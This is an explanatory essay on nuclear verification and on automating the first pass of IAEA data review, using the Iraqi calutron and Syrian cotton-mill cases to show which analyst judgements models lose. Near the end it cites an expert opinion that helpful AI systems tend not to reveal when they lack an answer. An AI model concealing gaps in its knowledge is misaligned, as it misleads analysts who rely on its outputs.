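# Expert judgement in arms control and nuclear verification when AI processes the data

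## How verification turns data into a finding, and where AI now comes in

Verification means using collected evidence to check whether a state complies with an agreement. The agreement may prohibit turning nuclear material into weapons, testing nuclear weapons, keeping chemical weapons or deploying more than a set number of missiles. States seldom take one another's word on these matters, so inspectors and analysts compare what a state declares with what they can observe.

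The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is the main body for verifying nuclear material. Its safeguards are the inspections, measurements and analysis it uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. Euratom, a second inspectorate run by the European Commission, applies its own safeguards inside the European Union under European law. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, monitors for nuclear explosions, although its treaty has never entered into force. Its network of some 300 sensor stations picks up acoustic waves and airborne particles, and analysts then work out where these came from (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and the destruction of declared stocks. States also monitor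 each other directly. Under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tracked each other's deployed nuclear weapons mainly by satellite, and under others they also exchanged declarations and sent inspectors to check them (Baker, 2023).

In all of these systems, raw data pass through much the same stages before anyone can say that a state has kept its promise. The data from a single IAEA camera illustrate these stages.

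### From a camera to a finding

A camera hangs above a spent-fuel pond, the deep pool where a power station cools fuel taken out of the reactor. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a state with the right chemical plant could separate and put into a weapon. The operator has declared how many fuel assemblies are in the pond and reports each transfer. The camera is meant to show whether anything else happens there.

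The first step is to record the data and get them safely to the people who need them. The IAEA puts its newer cameras in housings that reveal tampering, protects the images with three layers of cryptography and fits long-lasting batteries in case the power fails. The images then go to the IAEA over a secure link, or an inspector reviews them at the site during the next visit. The aim is what inspectors call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record since somebody last verified the material in person. This record matters most where people cannot go. Remote and unattended equipment helped to keep it intact at facilities in Ukraine that inspectors had trouble reaching, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its member states.

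The next step is processing, in which a person or a program sorts, filters, measures or labels the raw data before anyone evaluates it. Suppose the camera takes a picture every ten minutes. A year of footage is 52,560 pictures, and nearly all of them show still water. A reviewer goes through them and records the times at which the crane moves, something blocks the view, or a transport cask (the heavy shielded container in which fuel travels) enters or leaves the hall.

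At the evaluation stage, analysts weigh processed data from several sources together. If the reviewer has noted a cask leaving on 14 March, they check whether the operator's declaration lists one on that date, whether the radiation detector readings match, and whether the store that should have received the fuel recorded its arrival. The IAEA gives this work to a State evaluation group, whose members together have the expertise to assess everything relevant about one state. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes the three sets of information the group can draw on: the state's declarations, information from activities in the field, and all other relevant information, including satellite images, trade data and press reports.

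The same group also decides how much attention the pond should get. It maps the routes by which the state could acquire material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA classes a route of two years or less as near term, and it checks more often and more intensively where the route is short or the material is sensitive. Identical ponds in two countries can therefore need different amounts of scrutiny for reasons that camera footage cannot show.

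Suppose the declaration has no cask on 14 March. Most likely, a clerk entered the wrong date or the operator was trying out an empty cask. The IAEA asks the state about the discrepancy, usually by letter, and sends inspectors if the answer does not resolve it. An additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that most states with safeguards have accepted, gives inspectors access to places beyond those covered by the basic agreement. Follow-up can also fail, as in a case the IAEA (2026) reported to its board. In January 2026, it wrote to Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place. Iran replied within days that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable.

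In the last stage, the IAEA draws its findings, which it calls "safeguards conclusions" and publishes once a year, state by state, in its Safeguards Statement. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and drew conclusions for 179, according to an Egyptian press account of the Statement, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For 75 states it reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 63 it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) repeats both numbers and adds that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

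One camera contributes very little to a finding about a whole country, but each stage of verification depends on the one before it. If the reviewer misses the cask on 14 March, the evaluation group has no discrepancy to explain and nobody writes a letter, unless a seal or detector also recorded the event.

### Why the first pass is moving to machines

The usual argument for automation is that the workload is growing while the number of staff is not. IAEA figures for 2019, 2022 and 2023 support the claim about workload, with one surprise. In the table, a "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, and "locations" are places outside the main nuclear plants that hold small amounts.

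| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 216,448 | 230,754 | 235,939 |
| Facilities and locations | 1,324 | 1,353 | 1,367 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 140 | 159 | 165 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,425 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Days in the field | 13,140 | 14,066 | 14,302 |

The material grew by 9 per cent in four years while the number of cameras fell slightly, so a rising camera count is a poor explanation for the interest in automatic review. The review load was already heavy. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei point out in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (2022) that most installations have several camera systems running day and night, and that inspectors have to review the recordings. More of the data now reach headquarters or a regional office without an inspector having to fetch them, which saves travel but does not reduce the time needed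 for review.

The number of facilities and locations had passed 1,400 by 2025, according to El Balad. Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, expects the workload to "only keep growing", as the IAEA reported with its results for 2024. More than 60 reactors are under construction, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, thinks nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, according to The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. His projection is as much a hope as a forecast, since promoting nuclear energy is part of the IAEA's job. The new plants are a firmer reason to expect more data. Finland is about to open a plant that seals spent fuel in containers for burial deep underground, where inspectors will not be able to count it again. The IAEA is developing a system at the plant to analyse the instruments' data in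 near real time.

The IAEA says it has a core of over 275 inspectors for this work. In 2023 it had 848 safeguards staff, a regular safeguards budget of €162 million and a further €28 million in voluntary contributions. When the IAEA revised its method for planning inspections, it assumed that safeguards had to stay "within existing resource requirements". The revision left the expected number of field activities unchanged or lower for almost all states, and the IAEA named advanced technology, together with better randomised inspections, as the key to coping.

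Inspectors need to review the data quickly, as well as cope with its volume. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The IAEA (2025) told its board that it had reminded Iran of this goal in a letter of July 2025. Footage that is not reviewed for six months is of little help in meeting that goal.

An older cause is the reform of IAEA safeguards that began in the 1990s. Until then, safeguards concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and Baker counts repeated failures to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, and Baker finds no known major failure in its strongest form since, though an undiscovered violation would not appear in such a record. Analysts now had to go beyond the bounded task of checking a declared pond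 and satisfy themselves that a country had no secret plant. That work has no natural end, because any satellite image, customs record or technical article might be relevant. In 2023 the IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images. IAEA staff describe the volume and variety of the information as large and growing, and *Extracting the Signal from the Noise* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues, 2023) presents language-processing software as a way for analysts to find what matters in it.

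Models, meaning programs that have learned from examples how to sort or label data, now work on several of these streams:

- **Surveillance images.** By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review (deep learning is the technique behind most present-day image recognition) at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It has built the method into its next review program, to which a tool developed with the European Commission will add a second way of detecting objects.
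- **Open sources.** Software collects articles and other public items and helps to rank them, and an analyst validates what it finds.
- **Satellite images and environmental samples.** Schneeweiss and colleagues describe models under development that detect changes between satellite images, and others that compare particles from swabs taken at nuclear sites with a worldwide database.

Eight facilities is a small start compared with the 165 that the IAEA already monitors remotely. The IAEA refers to a "substantial reduction" in the time inspectors spend on review but gives no figure. It has also given its safeguards staff a chatbot for administrative work, which runs on the agency's own computers. People still make the findings. According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the report of a workshop with outside experts, AI can neither replace analysts and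 inspectors nor recommend conclusions.

### How a model can be wrong

If the operator of the pond moves a cask five times in the year, and each move takes two hours and so fills twelve pictures, then 60 of the 52,560 pictures are relevant. The base rate, which is the share of items that are truly relevant before any review, is therefore a little over one in a thousand.

The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a cask. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a picture for the reviewer. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.8 the model flags 54 of the sixty pictures that show a cask, and also flags one in a hundred of the other 52,500 because of reflections on the water or a worker in a pale coat. The six cask pictures it doesn't flag are false negatives, or misses. The 525 it flags wrongly are false positives, or false alarms.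 The reviewer has to look at 579 pictures instead of 52,560, and fewer than one in ten of them shows a cask. When the base rate is this small, even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false alarms than there are casks to find, so the low share doesn't mean the model is bad.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might cut the misses from six to one but raise the false alarms to 2,625. The reviewer would have more than four times as many pictures to check, in order to find five that the model would otherwise have missed. (These figures are invented, but any model that scores and flags items involves this kind of trade-off.) The reviewer sees each false alarm and dismisses it in a second or two, but a miss goes unnoticed because nobody looks at the pictures that weren't flagged.

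Each cask move appears in twelve pictures, so the model can miss six pictures without missing a move. It would almost never overlook a whole move if its misses were random, but they tend not to be. A cask of an unfamiliar shape, or a lamp that fails for an evening, can make the model miss all twelve pictures, and someone who wanted to take fuel out unseen would try to arrange this. The base rate of one in a thousand is for ordinary cask moves, not the diversions the camera is there to detect. Almost every pond goes almost every year without a picture of an actual diversion, so a model has almost no examples to learn from.

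The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that everyone knows which sixty pictures are relevant. When a person reviewed the whole year's pictures, they partly decided this themselves. An experienced reviewer might stop at a picture with no cask in it, because a ladder stood where none had before or because the hall was busy on a public holiday, and might pass over a cask because the refuelling had plainly run late. Analysts were using judgement even though their assigned task, looking for casks, was mechanical on paper. When a model gives them only 579 pictures, they have far less material on which to use that judgement. Whether that is a loss depends on what those judgements were and how often they were right.

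## Finding the judgements that analysts make while they process data

An organisation that wants to know what it would lose by automating a review has to find out beforehand. Two years after a model has taken over the first pass of the pond footage, the reviewer may have little to report about what used to catch their eye. The job description won't help either, because it lists only the assigned task. The organisation has to learn this from the people who do the work, while they still do all of it, although they often can't put what they know into words.

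### Why people can't simply write it down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described the difficulty in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, but few can explain how. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules.

Polanyi's remark doesn't explain why people can't tell what they know, and the reason matters a good deal for automation. The sociologist Harry Collins had studied physicists who tried to build a new kind of laser from published descriptions and failed until they spent time with someone who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguished three types of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but people keep it secret, take it for granted, or don't realise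 that a colleague lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and the senses, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, which a physicist can describe in equations that no rider can use. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, like the sense of what counts as polite, and a person learns it only by living among people who have it.

A pond reviewer has all three kinds of tacit knowledge. The reviewer may know that the crane driver at this plant always parks the hook on the left, but nobody has ever asked about it. A rule could easily capture that. Spotting a cask through glare on the water takes somatic knowledge, and a model may do this very well because it learns from examples and needs no description. Judging whether an operator's late reply is ordinary in that country or evasive takes collective knowledge, and a model trained on examples labelled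 last year learns how operators behaved last year. Some tacit knowledge can therefore be automated, and an organisation that assumes none can be will defend the wrong parts of the job.

### Interviewing analysts about one case at a time

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while they work, where an ordinary task analysis would record only what they do. One of its standard tools is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published in 1989. Klein had worked with fire commanders, who tended to insist that they made no decisions at all, so asking them in general terms how they decided got him nowhere. The method asks instead about a single real event and goes over it several times:

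1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident in which the expert's skill made a difference, and the expert tells it from start to end without interruption.
2. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the points at which the expert's understanding changed, or at which he or she could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points the interviewer probes. What did you see? What did it remind you of? What did you expect to happen next, and what else did you consider?
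4. The interviewer changes the facts. Would you have noticed with the lamp off? What would a newcomer have made of it?

In an invented example, a reviewer stops at a picture of a busy hall on a public holiday. The reviewer first says only that it "looked wrong". By the third telling, the reviewer has explained that the refuelling had ended three weeks earlier, that the plant normally runs a skeleton crew on holidays, and that the men were standing at the end of the hall where the casks come in. The analyst's list now has an entry with a cue (people near the cask gate and no scheduled work), the knowledge behind it (the national calendar and the refuelling schedule) and an action (look up the seal records for that day). A programmer could write much of this judgement as a rule in an afternoon.

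In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to analysts from the UK Ministry of Defence. They interviewed seven but excluded one whose role was very different. The other six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. One interviewer asked each of them about their role and a typical day, then had them describe a memorable piece of analysis from start to finish. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, starting from an existing model in which an analyst recognises a situation, fills the gaps by intuition, follows lines of inquiry and arrives at an insight and then a claim. Each analyst received a diagram of their own case and could check it, with every entry traceable to something said in the interview. The researchers then overlaid the diagrams and asked what expertise each theme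 needed and what expertise it built up.

Many of the judgements that the six analysts described come early in the job, in work that looks mechanical. Three described noticing a nuance or a change against a baseline, their sense of what is normal. Before anyone had asked a question, four had spotted events that might matter to the people they worked for. Experience also helped them judge what made a source credible and when they had done "enough".

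Hepenstal and colleagues then consider a program that would save analysts from having to read incoming reports by extracting names and places from them and filling a database. The analysts had acquired their baseline by reading those reports, and the researchers argue that without it they would be worse at noticing what is unusual, irrelevant or missing. They infer this from their interviews and did not build such a program to test it.

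The study was small, with six participants and one coder, and none of the participants verified nuclear material. Interviews can also establish only that an analyst relied on a cue, not whether the cue was any good. A safeguards organisation that repeated the study should ask about uneventful weeks and failed hunches as well as memorable successes. It should also have someone sit beside the reviewer and note every picture the reviewer stops at, since people in interviews leave out things they do every day.

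Interviews of this kind and the history of past inspections show that analysts make at least seven kinds of unassigned judgement while they process data.

### Recognising something nobody was looking for

In 1991 American photo interpreters and international inspectors uncovered an Iraqi enrichment programme based on calutrons, which most experts thought no country would use again. A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms, the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, slightly more than those of the heavier ones, and a collector is positioned to catch mostly the lighter atoms. The United States enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, then gave the method up for weapons because it was slow and expensive and used enormous amounts of electricity.

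The ceasefire after the Gulf War obliged Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and open it to inspection. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay, who was deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, recalls that the first inspectors carried out a fairly normal inspection and found nothing. Just before they arrived, American interpreters of satellite photographs had seen Iraqis burying a large amount of material beside the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. The site had been heavily bombed, so the interpreters assumed the Iraqis were cleaning up and didn't tell the inspectors.

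As the inspectors were leaving, one interpreter saw the Iraqis digging up the objects and starting to move them. He remembered seeing the same unusual shapes in photographs of a different site outside Baghdad, which he had worked on during the second week of the bombing. Nobody had identified that site as nuclear. A fresh look at the photographs confirmed the link. Kay stresses that no one knew what the objects were. He also calls it "real luck" that the same man had worked on both sites, given how many photographs and interpreters there were.

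The name came from another source, an Iraqi electrical engineer who fled the country during the first team's visit and described a huge calutron project (Davis and Kay, *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1992). Particles found on Western hostages, whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites and released in December 1990, may have been an earlier hint. An official told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991 that the particles pointed to calutrons, though nobody had thought them conclusive.

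A second team went in to find the objects. On 23 June guards kept the inspectors out of a military site at Abu Gharaib, where they could hear heavy equipment moving behind the fence. Iraq let them in three days later, but by then the site was empty. On 28 June they drove unannounced to a base at Al Fallujah. Kay had told his minders the night before only that the team would go "toward" a place it had already visited. The guards refused entry, but the commander let a few inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence, and from there they watched a long convoy leave by the back. Others drove round the base and photographed the trucks at close range, and they kept their film after Iraqi security men fired at them. The trucks carried calutron magnets, most of them from a plant at Tarmiya. Davis and Kay think the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year if it had reached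 its design output.

Accounts differ on the number of trucks and the size of the equipment. Davis and Kay put the convoy at about 100 trucks, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists at 60 to 80. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) gives the discs' diameter as 12 feet, while Davis and Kay give 4.5 metres (nearly 15 feet) for the largest magnet parts.

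In a better-known version of the story, veterans of the wartime programme looked at the photographs and recognised their old machines. A profile published by Y-12 gives this version some support. It describes John Googin, a chemist who joined the plant in 1944 and was still working there in 1991, when he helped to review inspection data and photographs from Iraq. According to the profile, he quickly identified the places where Iraq was trying to build plants like Y-12. He was well qualified to do this. Jasny's *John M. Googin* recounts that his first job in Oak Ridge was to recover the uranium that had not ended up in the product, and an enrichment expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "a fair amount of art" in running calutrons had never appeared in print.

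The profile's claim that missiles then destroyed all the sites Googin had identified doesn't fit the chronology, because aircraft had already destroyed the two big plants, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, during the war, before there were any inspection data to review. It also didn't take a veteran to identify what was in the June photographs. The day after the inspectors took them, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the team had been searching for calutron equipment. Davis and Kay mention no veterans. Googin probably did help to make sense of the photographs, but the breakthrough came from the interpreter's memory and the engineer's testimony.

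Nobody had been looking for calutrons because American analysts had discounted them as slow and inefficient, and most experts believed that Iraq was building centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. A 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had warned that calutrons might still attract a country with plenty of money, spare electricity and labour, but its list of 20 countries that had researched them did not include Iraq.

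If the same analysts had trained a model in 1990 to find enrichment plants in satellite photographs, they would have labelled centrifuge halls, because they expected to find them. Hardly anyone would have thought to label a half-buried magnet. The model would have applied the analysts' skill at spotting centrifuge halls to every photograph without fatigue, but it would also have reproduced their blind spot and discarded the discs along with the real rubble.

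The interpreters did less well than it seems, though, because they first explained the objects away, and the correction depended on who happened to be on shift. A similarity search, in which a program looks through an archive for pictures that resemble a given one, could have matched the two sites without relying on luck, but someone would still have had to decide that the discs were worth searching for. General-purpose models that describe pictures in words aren't limited to a fixed list of labels, so one might pick out an odd disc among the debris of a bombed site. An organisation can test this with archive images of objects that its analysts once failed to identify.

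### Explaining a pattern by local context

At Al-Hasakah, in north-eastern Syria, the experts made the opposite mistake and saw a weapons programme in a cotton mill.

The IAEA's investigators believed that A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran, had another, unidentified government customer. They searched satellite images of the Middle East. A Kuwaiti newspaper had claimed in 2006 that Syria had a secret nuclear programme in Al-Hasakah, and the investigators settled on the city's largest industrial complex, according to a report in Dawn. Its buildings closely resembled plans for a Libyan enrichment plant that had turned up in a Swiss investigation. The Independent noted that the covered car park also matched.

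The Associated Press (2011), which broke the story that November, also reported letters between Khan and a Syrian official, and said the site now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant with no sign of nuclear production. But the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs told The National that the issue was what Syria had originally intended to do there, and Syria had provided no information.

Paul-Anton Krüger, a German reporter, settled the question about the spinning mill in Al-Hasakah by telephone. His report appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011). Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, had posted a link to the mill's website, where Krüger saw makers' names on the machines in the photographs. A representative of one manufacturer told him that the company had installed machinery there in 2003, and remembered that the old machines being scrapped came from Textima, a state firm in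 the former East Germany. Krüger then called Jürgen Grobe, the chief executive of a successor of Textima, who said he had built the mill.

Grobe, chief engineer from the spring of 1981 until the handover in April 1984, described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite picture. The big hall held more than 75,000 spindles, twice as many as the largest German mills of the time, because there was open land and no reason to build small. The three halls beside it were warehouses for raw cotton, polyester and finished goods. The polyester hall was smaller than the cotton hall because the mill spun a blend of two-thirds cotton and one-third polyester. The Carnegie Endowment's *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria* (2011) had noted that the complex was much larger than Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but that size was unremarkable for a mill on open land.

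Lewis added a satellite image from May 1984 in which the mill is just visible. He takes it as hard evidence that Grobe built the mill between 1981 and 1984. The image proves only that the building stood by May 1984, and the starting date comes from Grobe's memory and the mill's own timeline. Another news report, *Engineer*, gives 1981 as the year Grobe finished. Neither date helps the centrifuge theory much, because Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, when the buildings were at least well advanced. Lewis also allows that the mill's resemblance to the Libyan plant might not be a coincidence, because the plant could have been meant to look like a textile factory. He clears only the mill of suspicion. Syria did have a secret reactor elsewhere, as most experts agree.

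Contextual judgement means interpreting a piece of data using facts that are not in it. Here, almost all the facts that mattered were outside the picture, including the polyester, the price of land and an East German export firm. A model trained on the layouts of enrichment plants would have given the mill a high score, correctly by its own standard, because the score would reflect the resemblance but not the reasons why it might be harmless. The IAEA's experts had none of those facts either. Krüger's contribution was knowing that people who sell spinning machines would remember where they had put them. A program that searches the web could probably find the website and read the makers' names much faster than he did, so that part of the work could be automated. Lewis doubts that the IAEA could have made the calls as easily, since a reporter can phone around without causing trouble.

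### Noticing what is missing

Tarmiya had no military defences or rows of fences around it. An analyst who knew how states usually guard a weapons plant could reasonably have taken this as a sign that Tarmiya was not one. Inspectors learned later that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the plant itself had not needed fences. The research and production sites that inspectors visited in 1991 also contained almost no paper, which is very strange for places where thousands of people had worked. Davis and Kay explain that the Iraqis kept moving the records ahead of the inspectors, who eventually found them in two buildings in Baghdad.

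To notice that something is missing, an analyst has to compare the data with an expectation. Some expectations are already recorded. If the operator has declared a cask transfer for 14 March and no camera shows one, a simple query will find the gap more reliably than a tired reviewer. The query needs the output of a model trained to recognise casks. But nobody has recorded that an engineering office should contain filing cabinets. A model scores what is in a picture, so it will not flag a missing object unless someone has first thought to check for it.

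### Judging whether someone is hiding something

Early in the war, a diverted American plane fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Until then, analysts had thought of Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, but they inferred from this reaction that the site was important. Similarly, they became suspicious of the reburied discs mainly because the Iraqis dug them up as the inspectors were boarding their plane.

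Timing of this kind is fairly easy to turn into a rule, such as one that flags any earthmoving within a week of an inspection. A model that scores each picture separately can't take the timing into account, because the pictures don't include the inspectors' travel dates. Hosts also adapt their behaviour. When the inspectors demanded to see the convoy from Al Fallujah, the Iraqis assembled a different one and let them spend two days documenting that it didn't contain what they had photographed. A rule based on how cooperative hosts behave would have cleared that convoy.

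Human sources need the same scrutiny. According to press reports, the Iraqi engineer claimed that his country had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors' best estimate in July was 3 kilograms at most. Officials believed much of what he said about the sites because he knew many of them, but they doubted the quantity because he had no first-hand knowledge of it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one official compared him to an assembly-line worker who fits a single part and tells people how fast the car can go. The officials' judgement rested on what a man in his job could have seen. A model that ranks reports by a source's past accuracy has no record to use for a defector who appears once. If it only marks a report as credible or not credible, it also loses the distinction between what he said about the sites and what he said about the quantity.

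### Connecting items across data types

The first team to walk through Tarmiya found a building of 80 by 120 metres, with 132 one-megawatt transformers in the buildings on either side. That is nearly 14 kilowatts per square metre of floor. Other buildings nearby had equipment for large-scale chemistry and massive air filters. Together, the power, layout and chemistry suggested electromagnetic separation to people who knew how such plants work, such as Davis, an accelerator specialist. None of these facts would have been damning alone. An aluminium smelter, for example, also uses a great deal of electricity.

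Trade data gave another link. Iraq had ordered the iron cores for its magnets from Europe as rough castings, to specifications chosen to look harmless, and finished them at home. A foundry later gave the IAEA its drawing, and inspectors found the final specifications in Iraq. Comparing the two drawings shows what the castings were for. A similar comparison made Davis and Kay suspect that Iraq had another centrifuge plant, because the centrifuges it handed over were too crude for the materials it admitted to having imported.

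A model that works on one data stream cannot make these connections, and it can prevent people from making them. If a customs filter discards an order for iron castings because castings are ordinary, the evaluation group cannot compare the order with the photographs. But once someone has made a connection, it quickly becomes a rule. By the summer of 1991, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was describing a high power supply per square foot as a distinguishing feature of a calutron building, and software could have searched for it from then on.

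### Sensing that the data themselves are odd

Kay went looking for the base at Al Fallujah with a coded description based on satellite photographs. The description had the landmarks on the wrong side of the road. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that this was because the interpreters looked at their photographs in reverse, so he had to mentally reverse everything. The interpreters had also assured him that the base had no back exit, but the convoy left through one that was too small to show up in the images. At Tuwaitha, the Iraqis had bulldozed rubble from neighbouring buildings into several structures, so that even a sharp photograph could mislead.

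An experienced analyst treats a picture as something that a particular instrument made under particular conditions, and that someone may have wanted to interfere with. Machines are better than people at some of the checks this requires. For example, a program can compare time stamps and find two identical frames among 52,560, which no reviewer will do reliably. But a model trained to find casks doesn't make these checks unless someone adds them. If it receives yesterday's image of an empty pond again, it will report with high confidence that there is no cask. The encryption on IAEA cameras protects an image only after the camera has made it, so it can't stop someone from altering the scene in front of the lens.

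### Deciding that a question deserves more time

The interpreters who attributed the buried objects to bomb damage had a good explanation and stopped looking, but one man continued. Much of what an experienced analyst contributes is deciding when to keep a file open even though the easy answer is probably right, and when to close it because more work won't change anything. At this point, several of the analysts whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed relied on coworkers to check whether anything was missing.

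A model's score can help to order the queue, but it measures how closely an item resembles the labelled examples, not the consequences of a wrong answer. Two images that score 0.4 are treated the same, even if one country is much closer to a weapon than the other. A programmer can add weights for this, but it is harder to build a system that will leave a question unanswered. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026) summarises a conference of former intelligence officials and researchers, where Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI said that systems built to be helpful tend not to reveal when they lack an answer. This was an experienced person's opinion, and the summary gives no measurements to support it.

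### How hard each judgement is to write down

To help grade a judgement, the expert writes down the rule behind it, a colleague who doesn't know the site applies the rule to new items, and the two compare results. Where they agree, the rule has captured the judgement, which can probably be built into software through code or labelled examples. Nobody has run this test on the seven judgements, so the grades below are estimates from the cases and the interview study. An organisation should replace them with grades of its own.

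| Judgement | What the analyst draws on | What a model trained on labelled items keeps | What it drops | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something expected is absent | Declarations, schedules, a sense of what such a place normally contains | Detections that a query can compare with a declaration | Absences nobody thought to list | Low where the expectation is on file, otherwise high |
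| Sensing that the data are odd | How the instrument works and how someone might fool it | Little, unless someone adds checks for duplicates and faults | Staged scenes and new kinds of fault | Medium |
| Connecting items across data types | Engineering knowledge, memory of other files | Labelled items that people can link later | Items that look harmless in their own stream | Medium once someone has found the link, high before |
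| Explaining a pattern by local context | Local industry, history, knowing whom to ask | The resemblance | The innocent explanation | High, because each site needs its own facts |
| Judging whether a source or host is hiding something | Timing, past behaviour, what a witness could have seen | Known warning signs | New deceptions, and testimony that is only partly reliable | High |
| Deciding that a question deserves more time | The stakes, the quality of the easy answer, colleagues' doubts | A ranking by resemblance to past examples | Reasons to keep a low-scoring item open | High |
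| Recognising something nobody was looking for | Memory of odd things seen elsewhere, hands-on experience | Objects that already have a label | Everything else | Very high, since a label needs a name |

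## Deciding when an expert's intuition deserves trust

An expert's judgement can be wrong even when it is very hard to put into writing. The photo interpreter who linked the buried discs in Iraq to a second site relied on a resemblance, and so did the experts who mistook a Syrian cotton mill for an enrichment plant. An organisation that tries to preserve all its analysts' instincts will keep the bad ones too, so it needs a way to tell which are worth paying to preserve.

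### What skilled intuition requires

The best-known answer comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Klein, who helped devise the critical decision method, had spent much of his career studying experts who get things right, while Kahneman had spent his studying people's errors, including his own. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he was convinced that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but his conviction persisted. After several years of comparing notes, Kahneman and Klein reported that they agreed on most of the question.

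"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works reliably only if two conditions hold. The environment must have stable links between the cues an expert can observe and what turns out to be true, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

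Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. When interviewed about particular incidents, they described a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Infections produce early signs, and nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast political events years ahead have neither advantage, and the experts Philip Tetlock studied made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

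An expert's confidence is not enough reason to trust their intuition. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and flimsy reports that repeat one another are very consistent. In some environments, experts can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. One physician in the early twentieth century often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the infection and made his own predictions come true.

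### Applying the conditions to verification tasks

Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that perform poorly. They don't discuss inspectors, but they think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. A manager should therefore apply the conditions to each task separately, regardless of the expert's job title.

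Recognising a cask movement on camera meets both conditions. Casks look much the same from month to month, and reviewers see many of them over the years and can usually settle any doubt soon afterwards by checking the operator's declaration or the seal record.

Identifying common objects in satellite images comes close to meeting the conditions for trustworthy intuition. Interpreters see thousands of trucks, and they can use a sharper image or a photograph from the ground to check whether they identified one correctly. They don't get this practice with rare objects such as calutron magnets.

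The physics that distinguishes an earthquake from an explosion is consistent, and seismologists get constant practice with earthquakes and quarry blasts. They get hardly any with nuclear tests, the events that matter most. Between 1999 and 2017 there were six confirmed tests, all in North Korea.

It is harder to assess how well inspectors judge operators' explanations for discrepancies, because they get less feedback on the explanations they accept. Inspectors who doubt an explanation ask for documents and often learn the truth, but if they accept it, they close the file and may never find out that it was a lie. Since most explanations are probably honest, an inspector who believed all of them could go for years without an apparent mistake.

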